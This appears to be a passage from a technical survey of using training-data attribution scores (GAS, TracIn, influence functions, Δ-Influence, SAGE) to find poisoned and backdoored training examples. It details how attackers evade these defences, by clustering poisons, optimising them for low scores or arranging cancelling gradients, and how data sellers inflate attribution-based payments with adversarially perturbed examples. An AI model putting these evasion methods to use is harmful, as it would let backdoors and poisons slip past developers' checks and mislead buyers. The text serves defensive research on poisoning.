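$$\text{GAS}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\eta_i}{b}\; \frac{\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i})}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i})\rVert}$$

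As before, $\eta_i$ is the step size at checkpoint $i$. The batch size $b$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Dividing by the length of the test gradient also keeps the few checkpoints where the test loss is high from dominating the sum.

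They compared the estimators on four published attacks, giving each estimator a known target and measuring how well it ranked the poisons above the clean data. In the text attack, 50 poisons among 67,349 clean examples made a language model misjudge the sentiment of a chosen film review. They attacked eight reviews, with ten trials for each. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when every poison ranks above every clean example. The table gives each attack's lowest and highest average AUPRC across its variants.

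| Attack | GAS | TracInCP | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text poison | 0.985–1 | 0.009–0.628 | 0.006–0.245 | 0.002–0.007 |
| Image poison | 0.848–0.962 | 0.464–0.602 | 0.171–0.265 | 0.066–0.150 |
| Image backdoor | 0.738–0.999 | 0.264–0.809 | 0.130–0.435 | 0.042–0.170 |
| Speech backdoor | 0.876–1 | 0.301–0.898 | 0.255–0.630 | 0.350–0.847 |

A random ranking of the text data would score about 0.0007, so influence functions were only slightly better than guessing. They did much better on the speech backdoor, where the network was small and the training set had only about 3,000 recordings. Influence functions can therefore find some poisons, but a defender can't count on them. The attackers in these tests had done nothing to lower the poisons' attribution scores.

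A longer gradient moves the model further, but GAS discards this information by dividing by gradient length. It therefore measures how well an example's gradient aligns with the target's, and no longer estimates the effect of leaving that example out. One might expect this to make GAS worse at finding examples whose removal matters.

Hammoudeh and Lowd checked this on clean data. They chose test photographs that models sometimes got wrong, removed the training images that each estimator ranked highest, and trained 20 new models on the rest. Removing the images ranked highest by the renormalised estimators caused at least as many errors as removing those ranked highest by the originals, at every fraction they tried. So the renormalised estimators were at least as good at finding influential groups, which a defender needs to find.

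Simple renormalisation can still miss poisons if a few layers dominate the gradient. In one network, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the target gradient's length. GAS-L, a variant that normalises each layer separately, did better than simple renormalisation on the image backdoors (0.805–1) but somewhat worse on the image poisons (0.769–0.942).

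### Masking

Both corrections can be worked through in a model with a single parameter. Suppose that an attacker inserts ten identical examples, each with feature 1 and label 1, and that no other data bear on the parameter $\theta$. The developer minimises squared loss with a factor of ½ and a ridge penalty of 1, which pulls $\theta$ towards zero:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(1-\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

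Setting the derivative to zero gives $10(1-\theta) = \theta$, so $\hat\theta = 10/11 \approx 0.909$. Removing one copy lowers $\hat\theta$ by 0.009, to $9/10$, while removing all ten lowers it by 0.909, to 0.

The Hessian is 11 (each copy contributes 1, and so does the penalty), and each copy's gradient is $-1/11$. The influence function therefore predicts that removing a copy lowers $\theta$ by $1/121 \approx 0.0083$. Each copy has leverage $1/11$, so rescaling multiplies the prediction by 1.1 and gives $1/110 \approx 0.0091$, the exact decrease.

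| Copies removed | True fall in $\theta$ | Influence function | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.091 |

The rescaled estimate is exact for each copy, but the ten estimates add up to a tenth of the true effect of removing all ten copies together. With $m$ copies and the same penalty, the single-removal effects add up to $1/(m+1)$ and the true joint effect is $m/(m+1)$, so the sum is too small by a factor of $m$.

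Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that adding up rescaled influences works well under certain conditions, and the copies show why one of them matters. They assume that different examples are "incoherent", meaning that they constrain the model in nearly unrelated directions. In least squares, the condition is

$$|x_i^\top H^{-1} x_j| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } i \ne j$$

with $\delta$ small. The left-hand side looks like leverage, except that it involves two different examples. If the examples are identical, it is equal to their leverage, which is as large as it can get for two examples with that leverage.

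The theorem covers the removal of up to $k$ examples, where

$$k \le \frac{1-h_{\max}}{2\delta}$$

and $h_{\max}$ is the highest leverage. For the ten copies, $\delta$ and $h_{\max}$ are both $1/11$, so the limit is five. Even at five, the theorem only bounds the error at about 0.08, which is more than the whole effect of 0.076. It has nothing to say about removing all ten.

The contrast between ordinary data and copies is greater in high dimensions. For random data, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that $\delta$ is around $\sqrt{d}/n$, whereas a typical leverage is $d/n$. For the truck and automobile data, with 2,048 features and 9,600 examples, $\delta$ would be about 0.005 and a typical leverage about 0.21, ignoring constants. The theorem would then cover roughly 80 removals. Adding a duplicate of one ordinary example would reduce that to a single removal, because $\delta$ is the maximum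 over all pairs. The estimate may still be accurate for larger removal sets that exclude the duplicates, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. But an attacker chooses the poisons and has good reason to make them alike.

GAS handles the ten copies better. Their gradients all point in the same direction, so each copy gets the same cosine as it would alone. With one parameter, though, the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so the example is a weak test of GAS. At the start of training, when $\theta$ is zero, each gradient has length 1 instead of $1/11$, so TracIn can detect copies that an influence function misses.

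### Looking for the most influential set

One response to masking is to look for the set of examples whose removal would change the prediction most, instead of scoring examples individually. This is easy with additive scores, because the predicted effect of removing a set is the sum of its members' scores. The best set of ten is therefore the ten highest-scoring examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins consider this kind of search one of the main attractions of additive methods.

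Masking can make the search return the wrong set of examples. Suppose the prediction on the target is the sum of the ten copies' parameter and ten other parameters, each of which is fitted to one clean example and adds 0.02. Removing one clean example lowers the prediction by 0.02, while removing one copy lowers it by 0.009, so the ten clean examples rank first. Deleting them lowers the prediction by 0.2 and leaves the attack intact, whereas deleting the ten copies would lower it by 0.909.

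A Newton step for the whole set of copies would give exactly 0.909, but the defender would have to know which set to try. With 20 poisons in a training set of 50,000, there are more than $10^{75}$ sets of the right size. Removing the top-scoring example, recomputing the scores and repeating helps only if each removal unmasks the next poison quickly enough. In the example, the defender would remove all ten clean examples before any of the copies, and then four copies before the effect of removing the next one exceeded 0.02.

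Statisticians also have a term, swamping, for when a group of outliers makes good data look bad. If we add one honest example to the ten copies, with the same feature but the label 0, the fit becomes $10/12 \approx 0.833$. The honest example has a residual of 0.833, while each copy has a residual of 0.167. Removing the honest example moves the parameter by 0.076, five times as far as removing a copy. A defender who deletes the example with the highest loss, or the one whose removal changes the model most, would delete the only honest one. A signed score avoids this mistake because the honest example pushes the prediction in the opposite direction from the attack.

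### Scoring examples in smaller training sets

Masking also occurs in real networks. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put a coloured square on 20 of 49,970 CIFAR-10 training images to create a backdoor. They computed influence functions for the resulting wrong predictions, averaged over 20 test images. Only 2 of the 20 poisons were among the 190 highest-scoring examples.

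To find out whether a better estimator would help, they measured leave-one-out effects directly by training 39 models, each without one image. The omitted images included all 20 poisons and the clean examples with the most extreme influence scores. Many of the poisons had effects nearly as low as those of clean images. Some of this may be noise from training, but even an exact influence function would not help the defender distinguish these poisons, because these effects are what it is meant to predict.

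Lin and colleagues trained models on random subsets, of different sizes, of a training set with 50 poisons and recorded the probability that each model gave to the attacker's label. The probability rose from near zero to near one as the subsets grew from about 10% to 50% of the data, or roughly 5 to 25 poisons. Leaving out up to half of the full training set made no difference, so an additional poison matters between those subset sizes but not in the full set.

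They therefore propose to score an example by its average marginal effect. Choose an inclusion probability $p$ at random, include each of the other examples with that probability to form a set $S$, and measure how much adding example $i$ changes the model's output $U$:

$$\text{AME}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\,\right]$$

If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, this is the Shapley value, which helps with the ten copies because it averages each copy's effect over all ten positions. The first copy added moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5, the second moves it to 0.667, and the tenth moves it only from 0.9 to 0.909. Each copy therefore gets 0.0909 instead of 0.0091, and the ten scores add up to the full 0.909.

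Lin and colleagues avoid retraining separately for every example by training a few thousand models on random subsets and fitting one regression that predicts each model's output from the examples in its subset. They use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, because they assume that only a few examples matter for a given prediction. If $k$ examples matter, the number of models needed grows only in proportion to $k\log N$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. They also add dummy variables that can't have affected any model, and use the dummies' coefficients to decide how large a real coefficient must be before they flag an example.

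On the dataset with 20 poisons, training about 2,500 models from scratch on subsets of the data found an average of 58.8% of the poisons, or about 12, whereas influence functions had found 2 in the top 190. On average, 95.3% of the flagged images were poisons. At 108.5 seconds per model, the time reported for a similar dataset, the training would take about three days, although the defender can reuse the models to investigate other predictions. Fine-tuning the finished model on each subset instead was nearly 14 times as fast, but it found only 0.8% of the poisons with the same number of models and needed six times as many to find 64.8%.

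High precision helps a defender find what caused a wrong prediction. It helps less with removing the attack, because about eight poisons remain, and in the ToxicTextCLIP experiment a small remainder was enough for the attack to work. An attacker can also weaken the assumption that few examples matter by using more poisons, which spreads the effect over more coefficients and raises the number of models the defender has to train.

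### Placing poisons close together

Attackers can create masking on purpose. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes an attacker who wants to raise a classifier's overall error rate and expects the defender to discard anything that looks anomalous. These defences use anomaly scores instead of attribution scores, but several fail for a similar reason. They compare each example with a dataset that already contains the other poisons.

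Koh and colleagues considered five filters, each of which removed the most anomalous 5% of each class. Placing the poisons in a few tight clusters gets them past three of these filters:

- A nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from their five nearest neighbours. Poisons in a cluster have each other as neighbours.
- A filter based on singular-value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in the data, removes examples that don't fit those directions. A large enough cluster becomes one of them.
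- A loss filter removes examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly. The model has more reason to fit a cluster than a lone outlier. In the one-parameter model, a single example has a residual of 0.5, but each of ten copies has a residual of only 0.09.

The other two filters measure how far an example lies from the centre of its class, either in all directions or only along the line between the two class centres. Clustering the poisons doesn't evade them, because a small share of poisons barely moves the centres. Koh and colleagues instead search for the most damaging poisons that stay within the distance these filters permit. One of their search methods uses influence functions to work out how to move each poison to raise the test loss.

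Koh and colleagues prove that clustering poisons to hide them need not weaken an attack, even though it gives the attacker less freedom over where to put them. For logistic regression and support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier) with two classes, an attacker can reproduce the parameters that any set of poisons produces by using copies of just two distinct points, one in each class. This doesn't increase the total number of poisons, although the proof allows fractional copies and assumes that the filters permit a fixed, convex region for each class.

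On Enron, a dataset of 4,137 emails for training spam filters, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, about 124 emails, even against whichever of the defender's data filters worked best. The 24% is the paper's headline figure for the attacks as a group. For the attack based on influence functions, the paper gives 21% in one place and 23% in another. A basic version of that attack, without clustering and two other improvements, never pushed the error above 10%. The attack would have been just as effective if the defender had not had the option of using the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters.

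With the same share of poison, the influence-based attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish but made no appreciable difference on handwritten ones and sevens. The classifiers were linear and the attacker knew both the clean training data and the test set, so these results are weak evidence of how well clustering would work against a deep network. The calculations also assume that the filters remove no clean data. Koh and colleagues point out that a cleverer attacker might use swamping to get the defender to throw out especially useful clean examples.

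An attacker can get around the deletion of exact duplicates by adding a little random noise to each copy. A defender could instead group similar examples and test the effect of removing each group, which would expose the ten copies together. But the groups are hard to choose, because poisons that look different may have the same effect on the model, and clean data also contain many near-duplicates.

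Clustering the poisons doesn't change the direction of their gradients. Poisons that lie close together and carry the same label usually have similar gradients, so if one gets a high GAS score, the others probably will too. To get past GAS, the attacker has to turn the poisons' gradients away from the target's while keeping enough of their effect for the attack to work.

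## Poisons optimised to have a low score

Many poisoning attacks already work by optimisation. The attacker starts with ordinary images or sentences and changes them step by step, so that a model trained on them becomes more likely to misbehave on the target. An attacker who knows which attribution method the defender uses can add a second goal to the same search:

$$\min_{P}\; A(P) + \lambda\, S(P)$$

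Here $P$ is the set of poisons. The attack loss $A(P)$ is small when a model trained on $P$ gives the target the attacker's label, and $S(P)$ is the sum of the poisons' attribution scores for that target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much attack strength the attacker will give up for lower scores. With $\lambda = 0$ the objective reduces to that of the ordinary attack, and with a very large $\lambda$ the search will probably produce harmless images.

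### From outlier detection to influence

Attackers can use the same kind of penalty against simpler defences. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) studied an attack on feature selection, the step in which a linear model picks a few useful inputs, such as particular words in a spam filter. The attack moves a training example in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. In their replication on toy data, the example ended up on the border of the region the attacker had allowed. When that region extends well beyond the real data, the poison does a lot of damage but a simple outlier detector can catch it, whereas a poison confined well inside the data blends in and has little effect.

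Frederickson and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for being an outlier from the quantity the attacker maximises. One version of the penalty is infinite when the poison is further than a set distance from its nearest neighbour and zero otherwise, so the poison stops at the edge of the data. Another version grows with the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, but they left it out of their experiments because the $k$-th neighbour changes abruptly as the poison moves and the search often got stuck. Both penalties stand in for the defender's real detector, which the attacker usually doesn't know.

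A penalty of this kind is easy to compute, because the distance between an example and the rest of the data doesn't depend on the trained model. An attribution score does depend on it, and the poisons change the model. To find out exactly how changing a pixel would change the score, the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run, without knowing its random seed. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this intractable for GAS, their score based on the cosines between gradients. Their attacker instead trains a private copy of the model on the clean data, saves $m$ checkpoints and treats them as fixed:

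$$\hat S = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i \in P} \frac{g_i^{(j)}\cdot g_t^{(j)}}{\lVert g_i^{(j)}\rVert\,\lVert g_t^{(j)}\rVert}$$

Here $g_i^{(j)}$ is the gradient of poison $i$ at checkpoint $j$, and $g_t^{(j)}$ is the gradient of the target with the attacker's label. Using more checkpoints makes the estimate finer, but the estimate is still for a training run without the poisons.

### Do the two goals conflict?

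Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the two terms to conflict. Attackers often give the poisons internal representations similar to the target's, and examples with similar representations tend to have similar gradients. The conflict seems strongest for Witches' Brew, a 2021 attack that deliberately aligns the poisons' gradients with the target's, because GAS measures this alignment.

However, the attack needs only the poisons' combined gradient to align with the target's, whereas GAS scores each poison separately. Suppose that $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the target's gradient and that there are 40 poisons with gradients

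$$g_i = u + w_i$$

where each $w_i$ has length 10 and is at right angles to $u$. If the attacker creates the poisons in pairs with opposite $w_i$, the sideways parts cancel and the gradients add up to $40u$. To first order, the set pushes the model towards the attacker's label exactly as hard as 40 poisons with gradient $u$ would. But each poison's cosine is now $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.1$ instead of 1.

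A real attacker has much less freedom, because the poisons must still look like ordinary images and the sideways parts have to cancel over many batches while the parameters keep changing. A cosine of 0.1 may also stand out if clean examples score close to zero. Still, the example shows that poisons with low individual GAS scores can, in principle, produce a strong joint push.

Unnormalised dot products are harder to evade in this way. Each poison in the example has a dot product of 1 with $u$, whatever its sideways part. The dot products must add up to the push that the attack needs, so the attacker can lower their average only by using more poisons. A defender therefore has a reason to compute TracInCP scores alongside GAS, even though TracInCP ranked unoptimised poisons less well. Clean examples with large losses may still outrank the poisons.

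### Choosing which images to poison

Some attacks add a fixed trigger to ordinary images, so the attacker can't optimise the poisons but can still choose which images to use. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on their image backdoor, which is meant to make the model classify photographs of cars as dogs when they carry the trigger. The attacker computed influence scores for 2,000 candidate images on a surrogate model and poisoned the 150 with the lowest scores. The surrogate had the same architecture, training settings and clean data as the real model. It also had the same random starting parameters, which an attacker would not normally know.

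Choosing poison images for low scores did little to hide them. GAS ranked the poisons with an AUPRC of 0.997 when the images were chosen at random. This fell to 0.925 when the attacker chose them using a surrogate trained on clean data, and to 0.940 when the surrogate already contained the backdoor. Every image still carried the same trigger, which presumably accounted for most of the alignment between its gradient and the target's.

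TracInCP's results were much less stable. Its AUPRC fell from 0.613 to 0.356 when the attacker used the clean surrogate but rose to 0.772 with the backdoored one. These figures come from one pair of classes with as few as five trials per setup, so the differences between surrogates may not generalise.

### Optimising the images

For a stronger test, Hammoudeh and Lowd added the GAS penalty to the image-poisoning attack that was hardest for their defence to detect. They did not use their text attack because it can only swap words, which limits how much an attacker can adapt.

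The image attack relies on a property of the network's last layer, which is a linear classifier applied to a list of features. The region in which such a classifier gives a particular label is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. To get a bird classified as a dog, the attacker takes correctly labelled pictures of dogs and alters their pixels slightly, until some weighted average of their features matches the bird's. If the trained model classifies all the altered pictures as dogs, it will then classify the bird as a dog too. The attack loss is the remaining mismatch, added up over several surrogate models:

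$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\lVert \phi_j(x_t) - \sum_{i} c_{ij}\,\phi_j(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_j(x_t)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the list of features that surrogate $j$ computes for image $x$, and the weights $c_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1 for each surrogate. Only the weighted average has to match the target, so individual poisons can differ from the target, which leaves some room to hide them.

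The penalty used so much memory that Hammoudeh and Lowd had to cut the attack down to 40 poisons and four surrogate checkpoints. They then tried several weights for the penalty:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 63.1% |
| 0.02 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% |

They used $\lambda = 0.01$ for the main test because it was the largest weight that did not noticeably weaken the attack. The standard attack had succeeded 77.9% of the time, and they describe the fall to 63.1% as a 19% loss for the attacker. But most of that fall had already happened at $\lambda = 0$, because of the smaller number of surrogates. The penalty itself accounts for 1.2 percentage points. The percentages match 54 successes in 84 attacks at $\lambda = 0$ and 53 at $\lambda = 0.01$, a difference of one attack.

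At that weight, the penalty made the poisons only a little harder to find. The average AUPRC of GAS fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for ranking the poisons, and from 0.86 to 0.78 for picking out the target among other test images. The second drop corresponds to an average rank of 1.28 instead of 1.16. The layer-by-layer variant, GAS-L, was already worse at finding the target, and its AUPRC for that task fell further, from about 0.51 to 0.37.

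The smaller of these changes could be noise. Within each class pair, the standard deviation between trials was between 0.13 and 0.26, several times the average fall in AUPRC. That fall came almost entirely from two of the four pairs, and for frogs that the attacker wanted classified as deer, the AUPRC rose from 0.827 to 0.858. A version of GAS that uses only the model's starting parameters did better against the attack designed to evade GAS, averaging an AUPRC of 0.73 instead of 0.65.

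Scaling down the attack reduced detection more than adding the penalty did. The average AUPRC for ranking the poisons was about 0.90 against the standard attack, which used 50 poisons and more surrogates, and 0.73 against the scaled-down attack without the penalty. This fits the claim that weaker attacks are harder to detect, and it suggests that most of the drop in detection was an unintended effect of weakening the attack.

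The steep fall in attack success at higher weights is better evidence that hiding from GAS makes poisons less effective. But the detection results cover only the weights 0 and 0.01, so they don't show how well the poisons were hidden at 0.02, where half of the attacks still worked. An attacker who can try again, or who has several possible targets, might accept that success rate.

### Removing the optimised poisons

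Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran their cleaning procedure against the optimised attack. Given the target, the procedure deletes the training examples with the most anomalous scores, retrains the model and repeats until the prediction on the target changes. The table compares the results with GAS for the optimised and standard attacks.

| True class → attacker's label | Attack success, standard | Attack success, with penalty | Poisons removed, standard | Poisons removed, with penalty |
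|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird → dog | 91.4% | 76.2% | 72.1% | 36.0% |
| Dog → bird | 80.0% | 57.1% | 54.1% | 21.6% |
| Frog → deer | 60.0% | 38.1% | 36.0% | 17.5% |
| Deer → frog | 80.0% | 81.0% | 88.9% | 85.0% |

The reported attack success after cleaning is 0% in every row because the procedure continues until the attack on that target has failed. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that success in this sense is tautological. The informative results are that the procedure removed at most 0.18% of the clean data for any class pair and changed test accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

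In three of the four rows, most of the poisons were still in the training set when the procedure stopped. In the frog attack, about 33 of the 40 remained. One explanation is that the defender found the few poisons that mattered most. Another is that the attack was fragile and retraining with a new random seed might have corrected the prediction anyway. The second explanation is plausible because only 38.1% of the frog attacks had worked to begin with. A useful control would retrain the model the same number of times without deleting anything. If the new seed helped correct the prediction, the attack could succeed again the next time somebody trains on the cleaned data.

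The lower removal rates can't be credited to the penalty alone either, because the standard attack used more poisons and more surrogates. Both differences could affect how many deletions it takes to stop an attack.

### How strong the attacker was

The result is encouraging for the defender, but it rests on one optimised attack against ResNet9, a small network that classified small photographs. Although the attacker had the clean data, the training settings and the pre-trained parameters, several choices made the attack weaker than it had to be.

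The first is the limit on memory. The penalty raised the requirement at least twelvefold, on graphics cards with 11.5 GB. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that normalising the gradients makes every parameter depend on every other, so that memory grows with the square of the number of parameters. That growth seems avoidable. Write $g$ for a poison's gradient, $v$ for the target's, and $\hat g$ and $\hat v$ for the same vectors scaled to length 1. The derivative of their cosine with respect to the poison's pixels is

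$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,(\hat g\cdot\hat v) = J^\top\, \frac{\hat v - (\hat g\cdot\hat v)\,\hat g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of $g$ with respect to the pixels. The fraction is one vector with an entry for each parameter, and standard software can multiply it by $J^\top$ without storing $J$. The penalty is also a sum, so the attacker can process one poison and one checkpoint at a time. This would be slower, but it should allow many more than 40 poisons and four checkpoints.

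The penalty lowers the sum of the poisons' scores, but the defender searches for the target using the $\kappa$-th highest score, with $\kappa = 2$ for this attack. Two high-scoring poisons can therefore expose the target even if the other 38 have low scores. A better penalty would focus on lowering the highest scores.

Because of these weaknesses, the small drop in detection is a poor guide to the most an attacker could achieve, though a stronger attack might not succeed either.

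Experiments can't settle the matter, but a proof could if it established that any set of at most $m$ poisons that changes the prediction on the target must include several with scores above some threshold. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave open whether target identification can come with guarantees. The example with cancelling gradients shows one difficulty for GAS, because a set of poisons can have a given first-order effect however small its individual cosines are. Dot products at least have a first-order bound on their average.

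Certified defences against poisoning instead limit how much any training example can affect the predictions. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, these defences can cause up to ten times as many errors on clean data. They can also prevent a network from learning a rare case from one or two examples.

### Δ-Influence

Defenders have since developed other ways of using influence to find poisons. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single test image on which the attack has worked. They compute every training example's influence on the model's wrong prediction, then recompute it after each of several changes to the test image. Each change combines a random new label with an ordinary alteration such as blurring or rotation. A poison's influence should fall sharply, because the poison trains the model to give one particular label to images with one particular feature. The method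 flags a training example if its influence falls by more than a threshold under nearly all the changes.

Li and colleagues tested this on three attacks and two datasets of 50,000 small photographs each. After they deleted the flagged examples and retrained the model, attack success was below 5% in all six cases. The next-best methods achieved this in three. The new label was mainly responsible for finding poisons, while altering the image reduced the number of clean examples flagged. For one backdoor on CIFAR-10, new labels alone found all the poisons, but only 6.3% of the flagged examples were poisons. Adding the image alterations raised that share to 13.3% without missing any poisons.

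The method still deletes far more clean data than Hammoudeh and Lowd's. Judging by the reported detection rates, it flagged about 900 to 4,300 images in each case, most of them clean. On CIFAR-10, it found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poisons, yet deleting the flagged images stopped the attack, while deleting the other 80.6% of the poisons left attack success at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that the detected poisons account for nearly all of the attack. But the flagged set apparently also contained about 2,800 clean images, which the method had selected for their influence on the target, and deleting those could have helped to correct the prediction. Deleting only the detected poisons would be a better test of their conclusion.

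All three attacks predate Δ-Influence, so none was designed to evade it. One obvious way for an informed attacker to do so would be to add a term to the joint objective that rewards a low training loss on the poisons. Δ-Influence uses ordinary influence functions, which give low scores to examples that the model has learned confidently, because their gradients are small. If a poison's gradient is small enough, its influence can't fall far when the defender changes the test image, and the poison may never cross the threshold. For many attacks, the added term would conflict less with the attack loss than the GAS penalty does, since a model that has learned the poisons well tends to fit them closely anyway.

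### SAGE

The filter in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, instead of using influence. A network trained on separate data converts the images into features, and the filter estimates the probability that an image is a poison from its similarity to the verified ones. With only 20 clean images and two poisons for comparison, it found on average at least 480 of 500 poisons in each of nine CIFAR-10 tests with attacks that use no trigger. After filtering, attack success was at most 5%, and the filter discarded at most 2% of the data. It was less effective against four backdoors, where the trained model still gave the attacker's label to between 13% and 46% of the triggered images.

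Han and colleagues discuss informed attackers but don't test any, whereas TraceGuard's designers tested their filter against attackers with full knowledge of it. An attacker could make the poisons less similar to known poisons, or more similar to clean images. Both are difficult without access to the network that computes the features, and even an attacker with access won't know which images the expert will verify. Han and colleagues consider it more fundamental to make the poisons differ from one another, so that a few verified ones reveal little about the rest. This third strategy requires no knowledge of the verified set, though it may make each poison less effective. The tests they propose for future work include adding an evasion penalty to an existing attack's objective, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did.

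Similar poisons mask one another, which keeps their individual leave-out effects low, but a similarity filter can find them easily. Making the poisons diverse may get them past the filter, but if they also constrain the model in different directions, they mask one another less, and a good estimate of the leave-out effect may expose them. Using both methods would leave the attacker fewer options. The attacker could try to evade both by making images that the filter's network represents differently but that have similar effects on the model under attack. This may be feasible because the two networks learn different features.

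## Perturbing ordinary data so that it earns a higher score

A seller who inflates a score wants credit for more value than the data add, and doesn't need to make the model misbehave to get it. The extra money the seller earns depends on how the buyer converts scores into payments. Sellers can also gain by copying data or posing as several suppliers, but in the attacks below one participant changes the content of what it submits.

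### Paying for places in the top k

Wang and colleagues consider a developer who collects new data at regular intervals and retrains the model each time. For every example $v$ in a validation set, the developer ranks all the training examples by their score for $v$ and pays a fixed sum to the owner of each of the top $k$. The rule comes from an earlier proposal for royalties on AI-generated music. Its rationale is that large scores are more reliable than small ones. If $Z_a$ is the seller's data and $V$ the validation set, the seller receives this share of the money:

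$$c(Z_a) = \frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{z\in Z_a}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[z \text{ is in the top } k \text{ for } v\right]$$

The experiments use $k = 100$, so a share of 1% means the seller's data fill one of the 100 places for the average validation example.

The rule considers only whether a score is in the top $k$, so the hundredth place pays as much as the first, and negative scores don't reduce the seller's payment. Suppose one training example scores 1 on every validation example, while another scores 10 on half of them and −10 on the rest. If it takes a score of 5 to reach the top $k$, only the second example earns anything, even though its average score is 0. A larger gradient can therefore make an example more profitable even if it doesn't point in a helpful direction.

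The seller has information only from the previous round, so Wang and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the old training data, that this data makes up most of the new training set, and that the old and new validation examples come from the same distribution. They also limit the seller to small changes to real examples, because invented data would be easier to spot.

### The Shadow Attack

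In the Shadow Attack, the seller knows the training algorithm and can draw data from the same distribution as the developer's. The seller trains 50 stand-in models, called shadow models, each on a different sample of such data plus the batch for sale. The seller then uses these models to estimate how the batch would score if the developer bought it.

The seller would like to maximise the number of places in the top $k$, but that number changes in jumps and so gives no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues replace it with the sum of the scores, using the plain gradient dot product as the attribution method because it is cheap:

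$$\sum_{j=1}^{50}\;\sum_{z\in Z_a}\;\sum_{v\in V'} \nabla L(z,\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(v,\theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the parameters of shadow model $j$ and $V'$ is a validation set that the seller collected. The seller adjusts the image pixels in ten small steps, each in the direction that increases this sum, without retraining the shadow models between steps.

For a given shadow model, the sum over $V'$ is the dot product of the image's gradient with the total validation gradient. The attack therefore makes each image's gradient longer or turns it towards the total validation gradient. This resembles making the image more useful for the validation set, at least for one small training step.

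The assumption about data is strong. In the MNIST experiments, the shadow models drew on a pool of 10,000 labelled images, as many as the developer had in the first round. A seller with that many images could simply offer more of them, unless the developer limits how many each seller may supply.

### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack needs no such data. The seller only needs to query the previous round's model and see its predictions, as a customer of a public service might.

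The attack exploits the high scores that many attribution methods give to outliers. The seller takes a correctly labelled image and changes the pixels slightly so that the current model is less confident in the correct label. Computer-security researchers call such an input an adversarial example and normally use it to fool a finished model, but here the seller offers it as training data.

The label stays correct because a mislabelled image, although also an outlier, would probably harm the model and receive a negative score. A developer could also find it more easily.

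The seller has no access to the model's gradients and has to estimate them from its outputs. For logistic regression on MNIST, the seller nudges each pixel $i$ up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the losses:

$$g_i = \frac{\ell(x + h e_i,\, y) - \ell(x - h e_i,\, y)}{2h}, \qquad x' = x + 0.03\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 for pixel $i$ and zeros elsewhere. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the estimate takes 1,568 queries. For neural image classifiers, Wang and colleagues use a search that needs fewer queries. It tries changing each pixel value by 0.1 in either direction and keeps any change that raises the loss.

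For text, the seller replaces the 15 characters that matter most to the model's predictions. The language model in this experiment reads only 64 characters at a time, so these changes are probably much easier to notice than the changes to the images.

### How much the share rises

In most image experiments, the seller supplied 100 of 11,000 training images. The Digits experiments used 30 images, and the text experiment used 20 passages from Shakespeare. The last column gives the ratio that Wang and colleagues report.

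| Data and model | Attribution method | Attack | Share before | Share after | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence function | Shadow | 0.98% | 4.77% | 456.1% |
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence function | Outlier | 0.98% | 6.31% | 643.9% |
| Digits, small network | Shapley value | Shadow | 1.52% | 4.35% | 286.2% |
| Digits, small network | Shapley value | Outlier | 1.12% | 2.18% | 194.6% |
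| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | Shadow | 1.12% | 4.67% | 417.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | Outlier | 1.12% | 6.68% | 596.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | Shadow | 0.95% | 2.13% | 217.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | Outlier | 0.95% | 1.76% | 185.2% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | Outlier | 0.35% | 0.92% | 262.9% |

The ratio is the new share as a percentage of the old one, so 643.9% means the share grew by 543.9%, to about 6.4 times its former size. The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by claiming that the Shadow Attack raises compensation "by at least 200%". The introduction's wording, "to at least 200%", fits the figures.

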